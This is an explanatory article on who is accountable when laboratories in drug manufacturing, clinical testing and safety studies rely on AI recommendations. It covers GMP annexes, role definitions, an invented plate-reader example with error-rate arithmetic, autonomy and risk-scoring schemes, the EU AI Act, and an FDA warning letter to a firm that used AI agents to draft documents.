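# Assigning accountability for laboratory decisions that rely on AI recommendations

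## How laboratory decisions are made and what an AI recommendation changes

Laboratories in medicine, industry and research now use artificial intelligence for work that used to require trained staff, such as reading culture plates, interpreting spectra, drafting specifications and choosing the next experiment. An AI recommendation is any output of these systems that someone uses to make a laboratory decision. It may be a classification ("growth" or "no growth"), a count, an interpretation or a proposed next step. A wrong recommendation can contribute to a contaminated medicine reaching patients or a false result reaching a doctor, so each decision that relies on one needs an accountable person. This is the named individual who makes or approves the final decision and must explain and answer for it.

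Much of the written guidance on this comes from the drug industry, where good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for making and testing medicines, has covered computers for years. The text in force in the European Union, the European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), applies to every computerised system used in GMP work and never mentions AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S, an international co-operation scheme for drug inspectorates, have drafted a replacement and a new Annex 22 on AI. Both drafts went out for comment in July 2025, as PIC/S announced in *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025). Paris reported in *European GMP Regulations* (2026) that the drafters had about 2,900 comments to review on Annex 11 alone. EMA's *3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of sending final texts to the Commission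 in the last quarter of 2026. In mid-November, the title of Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (2026) still called Annex 22 a draft. The 2011 text therefore still applies, and the drafts indicate what regulators plan to change.

### From measurement to use

In a drug factory, for example, technicians use monitoring plates to measure microbes in a clean room. A technician exposes a dish of nutrient gel to the air, or presses it against a surface, and then incubates it for several days so that any microbes on it grow into visible colonies. An analyst then decides whether the dish shows nothing, one colony, or a mark that could be a colony or a scratch in the gel. Most of the judgment happens in this second step, because there is no result until someone reads the dish. A reviewer then checks whether the data support the result, including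 whether it was the right plate, whether it incubated long enough, and whether the count matches what is visible. Finally, the company compares the count with limits set in advance, and quality staff weigh it with the rest of the record when they decide whether to release the batch.

A clinical result follows much the same route. *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, from ADLM, a professional association for laboratory medicine, describes the laboratory's oversight as running from collecting and handling the specimen, through validation and quality control, to reporting and clinical interpretation. The result then goes to a doctor, who usually sees a value and perhaps a comment, has no access to the raw data, and may act within minutes, whereas a drug company can hold a batch while someone rechecks the plate.

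In both settings, information is lost at each step. By the time a batch record reaches the person who releases the batch, it shows only the number 0, not the three days of incubation or the analyst's hesitation over a scratch. People later in the process can check that the number is within limits and that the right people signed, but they can rarely tell whether the number is correct. So it matters a great deal who reads the plate and what that person's signature means. Under the revision of Annex 11 that regulators have proposed, software would, where applicable, prompt signers for the meaning of their signature, such as "reviewer" or "approver", so that a later investigator would not have to guess.

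### Doing the work, answering for it, being liable for it

Someone who is accountable for a task must explain and answer for its outcome, even if someone else did the work. The draft revision of PIC/S's *Annex 11* states this distinction most clearly. A vendor, a service provider or the company's own IT department may supply some or all of the documents showing that a system works. The company, as the "regulated user", remains fully accountable and must review those documents, authorise their use and judge whether they fit the installed version. It must also be able to explain them from its own premises, though the supplier may help.

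"Regulated user" in that draft means a company, so the clause keeps accountability within the company but doesn't assign it to a particular person. The European Commission's text in force already requires formal agreements that clearly state each third party's responsibilities, and it treats internal IT departments as analogous to outside suppliers. A laboratory therefore can't assume that a colleague has taken on a duty just by installing the software.

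A model can perform a task, but it can't attend an inspection, give its reasons for signing or lose a licence, so a person or an institution has to be accountable for its output.

Legal liability is another separate matter. A party is liable when the law can make it bear the consequences, for example by paying compensation or a fine, or by losing a permission. Depending on the jurisdiction, the contracts and the facts, that party may be the company, the supplier or, less often, an individual. An organisation chart doesn't determine who is liable, and neither do the annexes, which contain no rules on compensation. The Commission describes its own annexes as guidance for interpreting the GMP directives. Health Canada's *Annex 11 to the good manufacturing practices guide* adopts the same PIC/S text, and Health Canada states that its guidance documents lack the force of law. Some laws attach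 duties to named roles, which is one reason to choose the names carefully.

Responsibility, accountability and liability can easily fall on different parties. For example, an analyst misreads a plate, the head of the laboratory has to explain to an inspector how this could happen and why no check caught it, and a court orders the company to compensate an injured patient. Naming an accountable person in a procedure does not by itself make that person liable for the injury or relieve the company of liability.

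### Four roles

The 2011 annex's glossary defines the process owner as "the person responsible for the business process". It defines the system owner as the person responsible for keeping a computerised system available and maintained, and for the security of the data it holds. Health Canada uses both definitions word for word.

These definitions are brief, and practice has added to them. In a laboratory the business process is the testing itself, and responsibility for it reasonably includes the AI system's intended use, which is the written description of the task, inputs and limits for which the laboratory has tested and approved the system. *The GAMP5 System Owner and Process Owner and Beyond*, a practitioner's blog post on the roles in GAMP 5, an industry guide to computerised systems, goes further than the glossary. It makes the process owner accountable for implementing and validating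 the system and for its continued compliant use. The process owner is typically the head of the department that uses the system, such as a laboratory manager. The system owner, often an IT manager, runs change control, manages user privileges and sees to patches. The blogger complains that too many organisations give system ownership to people too junior to handle the bigger risk questions. That is one practitioner's opinion, but it is easy to believe, because someone who can install an update but has no power to refuse it has little control over the system.

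The drafts give less help here than the text they would replace. The proposed Annex 11 still mentions both owners but no longer defines them. PIC/S's AI draft, *Annex 22*, mentions neither. It makes a "process subject matter expert" responsible for the adequacy of the intended-use description and for defining the acceptance criteria, which set the performance a model must reach in testing. A company might well decide that this expert is the process owner, but it would have to write that down because the draft doesn't specify this.

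No annex defines the scientific reviewer, the person trained to judge whether the data support the result. In some laboratories, this is also the accountable person. The closest provision in the 2011 text is a second check on critical data entered by hand, which another operator or validated software may carry out. This check catches a 12 entered as 21, but it doesn't establish whether 12 was the right count, which the scientific reviewer has to judge.

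A drug company's quality unit has the authority to approve or reject procedures, specifications and products, independently of production. In the EU, a Qualified Person also certifies at release that each batch meets the requirements. If a company records release in software, the European Commission expects the system to let only Qualified Persons certify batches and to record who certified each one.

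Who is accountable depends on what failed. The system owner is accountable if the plate-reading software is down all night. The process owner is accountable if the software works but staff have been using it to read a kind of plate that nobody tested it on. The scientific reviewer is accountable if a count of zero is recorded beside an image that shows an obvious colony, and the quality unit if a batch leaves the site while the investigation of that count is still open.

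### What changes when a model does the interpreting

Laboratories used software written by others long before AI, and few analysts have seen the code in their balances. But a programmer wrote the rules in that code, so a tester can check each rule against a specification. The draft Annex 22 covers models that acquire their function through training on data. Nobody wrote the rule such a model uses to distinguish a colony from an air bubble, so a reviewer cannot look it up.

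As partial substitutes, PIC/S would have companies record, during testing, which features of the input contributed to a classification, using heat maps where they apply, and log a confidence score for each output. A heat map can show that a model has been responding to the label on the dish instead of the gel, but it can't establish that the next classification will be right. For a plate, the reviewer can do better by examining it directly, although having already read "no growth" on a screen may influence their judgment (automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output against other available evidence). Repeating the interpretation of a complicated spectrum takes much longer, so the temptation to skip it is greater.

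Less visibly, the interpretation now depends on things that other people manage. Lighting is one of the draft's examples. As a lamp ages, the images darken and the model performs worse, although nobody has changed it. The company must also assess changes to the physical objects that the model takes as input, which would surely include a new brand of plate. A classifier usually produces a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Anyone who moves the threshold changes the balance between missed growth and false alarms on every later plate. The draft suggests that the model might mark very low-confidence cases "undecided", and somebody would have to choose that cutoff too. A supplier may also issue a new version of the model, which can behave differently on the same image.

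An analyst at the bench doesn't see when the threshold for a result has changed. The screen may show "no growth" on both Monday and Tuesday, even if Tuesday's result used a different threshold.

Clinical laboratories face the same difficulty with more parties involved. ADLM describes responsibility for AI systems as scattered among clinical departments, IT groups, research teams, administrators and vendors, and says it is unclear who validates a system, monitors it, investigates its failures and decides to withdraw it. Hospitals may also have little access to the training data or to information about changes the vendor makes after installation. ADLM is arguing for a larger role for its own profession, and its report gives no figures on how often these gaps occur. Its list of tasks is still useful, because each one needs a named person responsible for it.

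How much of this a company may take on is still under discussion. For critical GMP uses, the 2025 draft would allow only models that stay fixed during use and return identical outputs for identical inputs, which excludes large language models. After the consultation showed support for allowing them, EMA held an expert workshop on whether technical guardrails could make such models acceptable (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*, 2026). Two of its questions to the experts concerned accountability as well as engineering: what risks arise when the guardrails run on infrastructure outside the manufacturer's control, and how a manufacturer can keep track of changes in a cloud-based supply chain.

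### An invented laboratory

The laboratory and figures in this example are invented. A drug company's microbiology laboratory reads 2,000 monitoring plates a month, and 40 of them (2%) carry growth. An AI reader classifies every plate, detecting 97% of those with growth (its sensitivity) and correctly clearing 95% of those without (its specificity). An analyst checks its output as scientific reviewer. The head of microbiology is the process owner, a laboratory IT lead is the system owner, and the quality unit releases batches.

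Of the 40 plates with growth, the reader flags 0.97 × 40 = 38.8 and misses 1.2. Of the 1,960 without growth, it clears 0.95 × 1,960 = 1,862 and wrongly flags 98. Some counts are fractional because they are monthly averages.

| | Growth | No growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the AI reader | 38.8 | 98 | 136.8 |
| Cleared by the AI reader | 1.2 | 1,862 | 1,863.2 |
| Total | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |

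The precision, or the share of flagged plates that really carry growth, is 38.8 ÷ 136.8, or about 28%. Roughly seven in ten flags are false, even though the reader correctly classifies 97% of contaminated plates and 95% of clean ones. This happens because growth is rare. The 5% error rate on 1,960 clean plates produces 98 false flags, far more than the 38.8 true flags expected from 40 contaminated plates.

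Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The reader is right on about 1,901 of 2,000 plates, or 95%, but a device that declared every plate clean would be right on 98% and find no contamination.

The 1.2 contaminated plates the AI misses in an average month are the errors that could hurt somebody. If misses occur independently, a month with 40 contaminated plates has about a 70% chance of at least one miss, and the average over a year is about 14. An analyst who examines only the flagged plates looks at about 137 a month instead of 2,000 and cannot find the missed ones.

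Whether 1.2 expected misses a month is acceptable depends partly on the miss rate of the people who read plates before, which many laboratories may not know. PIC/S would require a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the laboratory would have to measure that process first. The 97% detection rate also needs scrutiny. If it came from a test on 100 plates with growth, of which the AI reader found 97, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from roughly 91% to 99%, and the expected misses from about 0.2 to 3.4 a month. At 40 contaminated plates a month, the laboratory would need two and a half months to collect a test set of that size.

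The figures can also change without anyone at the bench noticing. If a new threshold cut detection to 90%, the average number of missed plates would rise from 1.2 to 4 a month. If better cleaning halved the proportion of plates with growth to 1%, misses would fall to 0.6 a month, but precision would drop to about 16% even though the model had not changed. The analyst would then be dismissing five out of six flags. The IT lead might make the first change, and the production department, which holds none of the four roles, might cause the second.

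## Listing the decisions and setting what the AI may decide

Before a laboratory can name accountable people, it needs a register of the decisions to which AI contributes, with a line for each decision. The IT department's software inventory is not a substitute because it has one line per product, and one product can contribute to decisions of very different weight. For example, the same assistant may draft an email about a meeting and classify a result used for batch release. Any single risk rating for the assistant will be too strict for the email or too lax for the result.

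Bradley's trade-press article *AI in Regulated Labs* makes the same argument about validation, the documented evidence that a system is fit for its task. He reports that US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, updated in February 2026, assesses software function by function. A model that analyses chromatography peaks (the traces from which chemists work out what a sample contains) and writes results into a batch record has a direct role in a regulated process, while one that suggests which columns to order does not. Bradley also warns that suppliers may present AI features as standard parts of a laboratory's data system, where a software inventory can easily miss them. A laboratory is more likely to find them by walking through the testing process and asking what the analyst saw on the screen before each decision.

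A line in the list can still be too broad. "Deviation management", the handling of recorded departures from procedure, covers several decisions. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) separates two of them. A model might find and summarise closed deviations that may be related to a new one, and a person can check its output against the files. The claim that the same model can determine the probable root cause from the same files needs different evidence. A useful test of a line is whether someone could describe a wrong answer.

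### What an entry contains

Each entry needs six fields: the decision, what the AI contributes, the worst credible consequence of an error, the chance of detecting the error in time, how much autonomy the AI may have, and the accountable person.

Each decision is best written as a phrase with a verb, such as "record this plate as no growth", because, unlike "plate reading", it can be right or wrong. The description of the AI's contribution should include the inputs and their limits, in line with the intended use.

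A consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online describes what can happen without those limits. A drug company had built a tool that proposed a risk class for each deviation, and its quality staff approved every proposal. The tool was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the company also used it at a packaging site. There it rated events low or medium when it didn't find words from its training data, such as "sterile", including some events that should have been rated high. Each classification had looked reasonable to the person approving it, and the consultant found the pattern only by comparing several months of results by site.

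This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it is a good reason to make detection a separate field. Approving the classifications one at a time was unlikely to expose the error, but comparing sites had a good chance of doing so. An entry of "Reviewed by quality" would have hidden that difference. The field should state the step at which somebody would notice the error, what information they would have, and whether they would notice before anyone was harmed.

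Whoever fills in the consequence field should describe how the error could hurt a person, so "incorrect record" is not enough. The permitted autonomy depends on both the consequence of the error and how likely someone is to notice it. A severe error that nobody would notice calls for more human involvement than one the next person would catch. The last field needs a person's name, or a rule that identifies one person for each result, so that a specific person rather than a department can explain why they signed.

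### Five stages of autonomy

The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE) has defined a five-stage scale that suits the autonomy field. *The Role of Humans in the AI Age* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2026) describes the stages. The laboratory examples below are invented.

| Stage | What the AI does | Laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs in parallel, with no effect on decisions | A new plate reader classifies plates for three months while analysts work without seeing its output |
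| 2 | Supports a decision that a person actively makes for every output | The reader proposes "growth" or "no growth", and an analyst examines each plate and decides |
| 3 | Carries out a step, under a person's control and correction | Software marks the peaks in a chromatogram and calculates the result, and a chemist corrects the marks |
| 4 | Carries out a step and controls itself, alerting a person when an input or output is outside the set range | The reader records "no growth" itself and sends blurred images to an analyst |
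| 5 | Carries out a step and both controls and corrects itself | The reader tracks its own error rate and resets its threshold |

At stage 2 the person decides, using the AI's output as one input. At stage 3 the AI does the work and the person corrects it, so an error that nobody spots goes into the result. At stage 4 the person sees only the cases the system sends them.

Stockton and colleagues place radiology software at stage 2, language models that draft validation documents at stage 3, and automated inspection of filled injection containers at stage 4. They expect some uses to move to higher stages. For example, software that extracts data from reports of drug side effects might start at stage 2 and reach stage 3 or 4 for recurring cases, once it has proved reliable.

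Each decision has its own stage, just as it has its own risk. Suppose the analyst in the plate laboratory examines only the 137 plates a month that the reader flags. Decisions on those plates are at stage 2. Nobody takes an active step on the other 1,863, so the reader is working at stage 4, and it meets even that definition only if it alerts someone to unsuitable images. A procedure that described the reader as "decision support" would therefore be accurate only for the 137 flagged plates.

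ISPE's scale describes how much the AI does alone. It doesn't determine how much is acceptable, which depends on what an error could cause.

### Scoring the consequences

A subcommittee on water laboratories tried to connect the two in a draft framework for environmental testing, produced in July 2026 and posted by the California Water Boards. The framework multiplies a score for severity by a score for reliance, each from 1 to 5.

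| Score | Severity: the worst credible impact of a wrong output | Reliance: how directly the work depends on the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Negligible, as in formatting text | Occasional advice that nobody keeps or uses for laboratory decisions |
| 2 | Minor and easily corrected | Infrequent support, with staff independently verifying the complete output |
| 3 | Moderate: rework, delay or a wrong preliminary conclusion | Regular assistance, with mandatory human review |
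| 4 | Major: could affect a test, investigation or regulated record | Material influence on a decision, with final approval by qualified staff |
| 5 | Critical: could cause harm or the release of invalid data | Automatic action with little or no independent review |

The product sets the minimum controls. A score of 1 or 2 requires little more than guidance on use, a confidentiality check and an accountable user. For scores of 3 to 5, the laboratory must also document the intended use, test representative outputs and have a person review them. Scores of 6 to 9 add a formal risk assessment, acceptance criteria and tests with deliberately difficult inputs. For scores of 10 to 16 (Tier 4), quality assurance must approve the use, and the laboratory needs a supplier assessment, independent verification, change control and an audit trail. For scores above 16 (Tier 5), the laboratory must validate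 the tool throughout its life and monitor it, or prohibit the use if adequate control isn't feasible.

Some uses go to a high tier whatever their score. AI that interprets raw analytical data must be in Tier 4 or higher, and AI that can release results without human intervention must be in Tier 5 or prohibited.

For the plate reader, a wrong "no growth" could let a contaminated batch through, so its severity is 5. If nobody looks at the cleared plates, reliance is also 5 and the product is 25. If an analyst examines each one with the reader's result on the screen, reliance falls to 4 and the product to 20, which is still Tier 5. A wrong "growth" mainly causes extra work, so flagged plates score 3 × 4 = 12, or Tier 4. The plate reader's decisions therefore fall into two tiers, but a register that listed software rather than decisions would assign it only one.

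Raters could disagree about the scores. The draft lists chromatogram review as an example of severity 4 but gives severity 5 to an AI that identifies peaks and proposes how to measure them. A rater who chose 4 for the cleared plates would get 16 instead of 20, which would put them one tier lower. The laboratory should record its reason for the score as well as the number.

The framework doesn't score likelihood, so a reader that detects 97% of growth gets the same rating as one that detects 70%. This makes sense for deciding how thoroughly to vet a tool before anyone knows its error rate, but a laboratory can't use the rating to judge whether the tool is good enough to use.

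Detection is not scored separately either, but it affects the score through a condition on human review. Review lowers the score only if it is independent, competent, documented where necessary and able to detect the failure in question. Review by an analyst who never sees the cleared plates does not meet the last condition.

Another member's worksheet in the same document instead adds up five factors, including how easily staff can identify a failure and how serious an unidentified one would be. Measuring chromatogram peaks by hand scores 11, just inside the top tier. Another proposal bans AI from interpreting raw instrument data, which would presumably rule out the plate reader. The members clearly hadn't settled whether such tools need strict control or prohibition, so a drug laboratory can borrow the scoring method but shouldn't cite it as an agreed standard.

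### Releasing results by rule

For decades, clinical laboratories have let software release results without individual review. In autoverification, software checks each result against approved rules, releases those that pass and holds the rest for a person. This is the best-established example of a laboratory delegating release, although it usually relies on rules that people wrote rather than on a trained AI model.

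Under a hypothetical rule for blood potassium, the software may release a result between 3.0 and 6.0 mmol/L if the latest quality-control sample was within limits, the analyser reported no fault, the specimen shows no sign of burst red cells, and the value is within 1.0 mmol/L of the patient's previous one. A result of 4.1 that meets every condition reaches the doctor in seconds. The software holds a result of 5.8 from a specimen with burst red cells, because those cells leak potassium and the patient's true value may be normal. Staff also need a way to suspend all automatic release, for instance when they discover a faulty batch of reagent.

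Specialist staff usually propose the rules, and the laboratory director approves them before use. To test the rules, staff enter results at and on either side of each limit, such as 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 for a limit of 6.0, and check that the software releases and holds the right ones. They also compare the software's decisions on past results with those of experienced reviewers. They repeat the relevant tests when someone changes a rule, the analyser or the software.

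Nobody individually signs off on the 4.1 result, so the director who approved the rule is the natural person to answer for it. The director also has to accept that the rule will miss some errors. If a nurse puts the wrong patient's label on a tube, a value of 4.1 will pass unless the two patients' values differ enough.

The plate laboratory could copy this arrangement for approval and suspension, but not the tests. A tester can check a cutoff of 6.0 mmol/L with one value above it and one below, but an image has no equivalent cutoff. The laboratory has to run the reader on a large sample of plates and estimate its error rate, with some sampling uncertainty.

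### What the European draft would rule out

PIC/S's draft Annex 22 instead sorts models by type. It covers critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these it allows only static (fixed) and deterministic (repeatable) models, which rules out generative AI, including large language models. For other GMP work, companies may use generative AI if qualified staff take responsibility for checking that the outputs are suitable.

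The plate reader can qualify as long as it doesn't learn from the analysts' corrections while in use. These rules still allow ISPE's stage 4, but they would exclude a stage 5 reader that continuously retrained itself.

The reasoning about language models is less rigorous than it appears. With the right settings, a language model can in principle give the same answer every time, but that answer can still be fabricated. Repeatability helps a tester reproduce an error, but it does not show how often errors occur.

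Drapeau's commentary offers better grounds for caution, although he doubts that the ban will survive. A company that buys a language model usually can't show that its test cases were absent from the training data. The model's explanation of an answer is also generated text and may not reflect how the model produced the answer. A false statement can have a high probability score, so flagging low-scoring answers as "undecided" gives little protection. The supplier may also change the model in ways the company can't see. But Drapeau also points out that drug factories have always relied on people, who vary from day to day, and have managed that variation by qualifying them for particular tasks.

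ISPE (2025) asked the drafters to allow generative, probabilistic and continuously learning models in critical uses where a company can justify them. It argued that restricting companies to static models would hold back innovation. It also argued that dividing uses into critical and non-critical oversimplifies a spectrum of risk, and suggested a graduated scale like the FDA's. Finally, it objected that the draft doesn't define "direct impact", so cautious companies might treat almost everything as critical. The innovation argument does little to show that these models would be safe, but ISPE is right that the term needs a definition. For example, a monthly summary of plate counts may influence when a clean room gets cleaned, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that impact is direct.

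The regulators took the criticism seriously. In *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, O'Connell (2026) interviewed Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's group of GMP inspectors. Cuddy said the drafters would decide whether the text could shift its focus from the type of model to the model's impact and ways to reduce the risk.

On 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA held a workshop on guardrails, the technical checks around a model that block or flag bad outputs. The first day was open, and the second was closed to all but the drafting group. EMA's questions included whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. An answer would be very useful to anyone compiling a register, because it would in effect list the decisions to keep away from generative AI.

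EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) gave the presentations on all six topics to speakers from industry and professional associations, including ISPE, although EMA had also invited academics and regulators. The drafters could hear other views in the discussions and on the closed day, but the presentations came mostly from organisations whose members want to use the technology.

Annex 22 had drawn about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online, and was still a draft in November. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting on data and AI, give early 2027 as the publication date, shortly after the final text is due at the Commission. A laboratory completing its register in December 2026 should therefore plan for either outcome. If each entry states whether the model is static, deterministic or generative, the laboratory can quickly find the entries a new text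 would affect.

### Three entries for the plate laboratory

The invented microbiology laboratory might complete its first three entries as follows. The laboratory has chosen to use the Californian scales for the scores.

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Record a plate as "no growth" after the reader clears it | Confirm or dismiss growth on a plate the reader flags | Send production the monthly summary of counts |
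| AI contribution | Static, deterministic classifier gives a verdict, for listed plate types and at a fixed threshold | Same classifier marks the suspected colony | Generative language model drafts the text from signed counts |
| Worst credible consequence | Company releases a contaminated batch | Analyst dismisses a real colony, with the same result | Summary omits a rising trend, and extra cleaning starts late |
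| Chance of detecting an error | Low: only the analyst sees the plate, and later staff see a zero | Good for a false flag, low for a colony wrongly dismissed | Good: the signed counts are available for comparison |
| Permitted autonomy | Stage 2: analyst examines every plate | Stage 2: analyst examines every flagged plate | Stage 3: head of microbiology corrects and sends the text |
| Accountable person | The analyst who signs the plate record | The analyst who signs the plate record | The head of microbiology, by name |
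| Severity × reliance | 5 × 4 = 20, Tier 5 | 3 × 4 = 12, Tier 4 | 3 × 3 = 9, Tier 3 |

Stage 2 takes a lot of analyst time for entry 1. If the analyst spends 30 seconds on each plate, examining the 1,863 cleared plates takes about 15.5 hours a month. If the analyst catches three in four of the contaminated plates that the reader misses, the number that get through falls from 1.2 a month to 0.3. Each additional contaminated plate caught therefore takes roughly 17 hours of work, which a company may well consider a small expense compared with recalling a batch. The three-in-four figure is an assumption, and the laboratory would have to measure the actual rate before relying on it.

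The score in entry 2 doesn't reflect the more dangerous error, which is the analyst's. The Californian draft scores the effect of a wrong AI output, and a false flag does little harm. But after dismissing 98 false flags in a month, the analyst may dismiss a real colony too. The entry should record that risk.

Entry 3 stays in Tier 3 only if the laboratory runs the language model in its own controlled environment, without a connection to the laboratory data system, and keeps the summary out of regulated records. Otherwise, the use moves to Tier 4. The entry should also prohibit using the summary for batch release, which supports treating the use as non-critical under the European draft.

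The threshold is part of entry 1, so the IT lead can't change it without reopening the entry. If a new setting missed 4 plates a month, an analyst who caught three in four of them would still let one through each month. The head of microbiology, as process owner, would have to decide whether to accept that error rate before the new setting went live.

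## Naming the person who answers for the final decision

The last field of a register entry names the person who answers for the final decision, and the laboratory isn't always free to choose that person. Drug regulations, clinical testing regulations and the rules for safety studies already specify who must answer for certain decisions, and none of these provisions makes an exception for decisions made with the help of software.

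### Whom the rules already name

In the United States, the quality unit gets its authority from 21 CFR 211.22, which calls it the quality control unit. According to *Responsibilities of quality control unit* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, that authority covers ingredients, containers, labelling, finished products, and every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. This would presumably include the procedure for using an AI plate reader. Under a related rule, the eCFR's *Production record review*, the unit reviews and approves all production and control records.

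These powers belong to a unit rather than a person. The unit's responsibilities must be written down, and that document is the natural place to record what each member may sign for.

European law assigns responsibility to an individual. The European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001) requires every licensed manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person permanently and continuously at its disposal. The European Commission's *EU Guidelines for Good Manufacturing Practice for Medicinal Products* (2013) allow that person's responsibilities to pass only to another Qualified Person.

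The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015) requires the Qualified Person to ensure only three things personally: that the manufacturing licence permits certification, that the company has met any extra national requirements, and that the certification is in the register. Trained staff or third parties may take on another 21 tasks, such as checking that test methods are still in their validated state, that results meet the specification and that investigations have gone far enough. But the Qualified Person remains responsible for all 21 and needs continuing assurance that it is reasonable to rely on the system behind them. So a Qualified Person doesn't have to look at plates, but does need current evidence that the AI reader still performs as it did in testing, not just a note from IT that the software is running.

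Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) regulations, the director of a US clinical laboratory is responsible for its whole operation. For highly complex tests, the eCFR's *Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities* lets the director delegate duties to qualified supervisors, consultants and testing staff, but the director remains responsible for ensuring that they perform those duties properly. ACHC's *Delegation of Laboratory Director Responsibilities* (2022), a chart from an accreditation body, lists this oversight duty separately from the duties a director may delegate.

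*Laboratory Director Delegation of Responsibilities*, a job aid from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lets the director make the general supervisor responsible for ensuring that staff correct a test system that strays from its performance limits and report patient results only when it works properly. If an AI reader starts failing on a Saturday, it makes sense for that supervisor to stop it. The director must also specify in writing which procedures each person may perform and whether a supervisor or the director has to review a result before it goes out. A clinical laboratory can use these written instructions to name the people who may report results based on AI recommendations.

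Safety studies of chemicals and medicines follow rules known as good laboratory practice (GLP), which put a study director in charge of each study. The US Environmental Protection Agency's version (in the eCFR) and the FDA's (reproduced by FindLaw) both give the director overall responsibility for the technical conduct of the study and for interpreting, analysing, documenting and reporting its results. Both call this person the "single point of study control". A study has only one director at a time, because two could give conflicting instructions. The director can delegate parts of the work, and guidance from the OECD, which publishes the international GLP principles, lets a principal investigator take responsibility for a phase at a remote site. But if an AI model grades the tissue slides, the study director still answers for the conclusions drawn from them.

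Many other testing laboratories work to ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration that has no equivalent of the study director. Instead, the laboratory authorises particular people for particular activities, including analysing results, giving opinions on them and approving reports. These laboratories have the most freedom to choose who answers for a decision, so their written authorisations matter most.

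All of these rules allow some of the work to be delegated while responsibility stays at the top. None of them specifies which analyst answers for an individual plate reading, so the laboratory has to decide that itself.

### Whether the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output and to stop the system, according to the Commission's *Article 14* page.

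These duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and much laboratory AI probably falls outside that class. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm's summary, lists the areas in which some systems are high-risk because of their use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Reading monitoring plates in a drug factory isn't among them. A forensic laboratory that works for the police should still check the law-enforcement entry, and any laboratory that uses AI to rate its analysts' performance should check the employment entry. For systems used in the listed areas, the duties apply from 2 December 2027.

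Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. An AI-based diagnostic test used in a clinical laboratory could be one of these, if the law on diagnostics requires an outside body to assess it. Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules for these systems apply from 2 August 2028. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*, written while the text was still provisional, noted that diagnostics hadn't received the exemption given to machinery and would probably have to meet both sets of rules. Laboratory robots may count as machinery. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into the machinery rules, also from 2 August 2028.

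*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect in July 2026, set the new dates. The European Commission can still limit the AI Act where other product law contains equivalent requirements, so a clinical laboratory should check again before 2028.

The invented plate laboratory seems to fall outside both groups. Its reader examines the factory environment rather than patients' specimens, and GMP rules apply to it in any case. The laboratory could still adopt the conditions in Article 26, which are sensible for anyone overseeing a machine.

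### The Purolea warning letter

In April 2026 the FDA sent *Warning Letter 320-26-58* to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The firm had used AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records. Among other problems, investigators found in October 2025 that the firm had distributed drugs without process validation, the studies that show whether a manufacturing process reliably yields a product that meets its specification. The owner said she hadn't known validation was legally required because the AI agent had never told her.

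The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.22(c), the rule under which the quality unit approves or rejects procedures and specifications, because nobody had properly reviewed the AI-generated documents. It cited 21 CFR 211.100, which covers production and process controls, for the missing validation. Both are ordinary GMP rules. *Won't Get Fooled Again*, from the law firm AGG, points out that the FDA has no specific provision on AI use to cite.

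Purolea had stopped making drugs by then. If it starts again and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The FDA also reminded the owner that she is responsible for the quality of her drugs whatever she has agreed with contractors. Using a chatbot presumably doesn't reduce that responsibility either.

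A review of the AI's documents might not have caught the missing validation. A reviewer can find a wrong limit by checking a specification line by line, but a missing study doesn't appear on any line. Only someone who knows that the law requires process validation will notice that nobody has done it. An attorney interviewed by Eglovitch in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) thought the problem was that nobody had reviewed the drafts and nobody at the firm knew enough about GMP to recognise that the AI was wrong. She didn't think the FDA objected to drafting documents with AI. Having the same people sign every page would still have left the firm without validation.

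The letter is weaker evidence about AI-read test results because it concerned documents, which a company writes once and can take a week to check. Read literally, "any output" would include every plate reader result, but the FDA's examples were procedures and specifications, and a warning letter to one firm doesn't set a rule for others. The letter therefore doesn't settle whether a laboratory's quality unit should clear 2,000 plate readings a month one at a time.

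Investigators also saw insects, filth and leaves in Purolea's building, and the firm had released products without testing them for microbes. It would very likely have received a warning letter even if it had not used AI. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* counts the letter as the fourth to mention AI, though AGG thinks it is the first to deal specifically with reliance on AI.

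### Errors that nobody could predict

Purolea's owner could have learned about process validation by reading the regulations. It is harder to say who should answer for an error that nobody could have foreseen.

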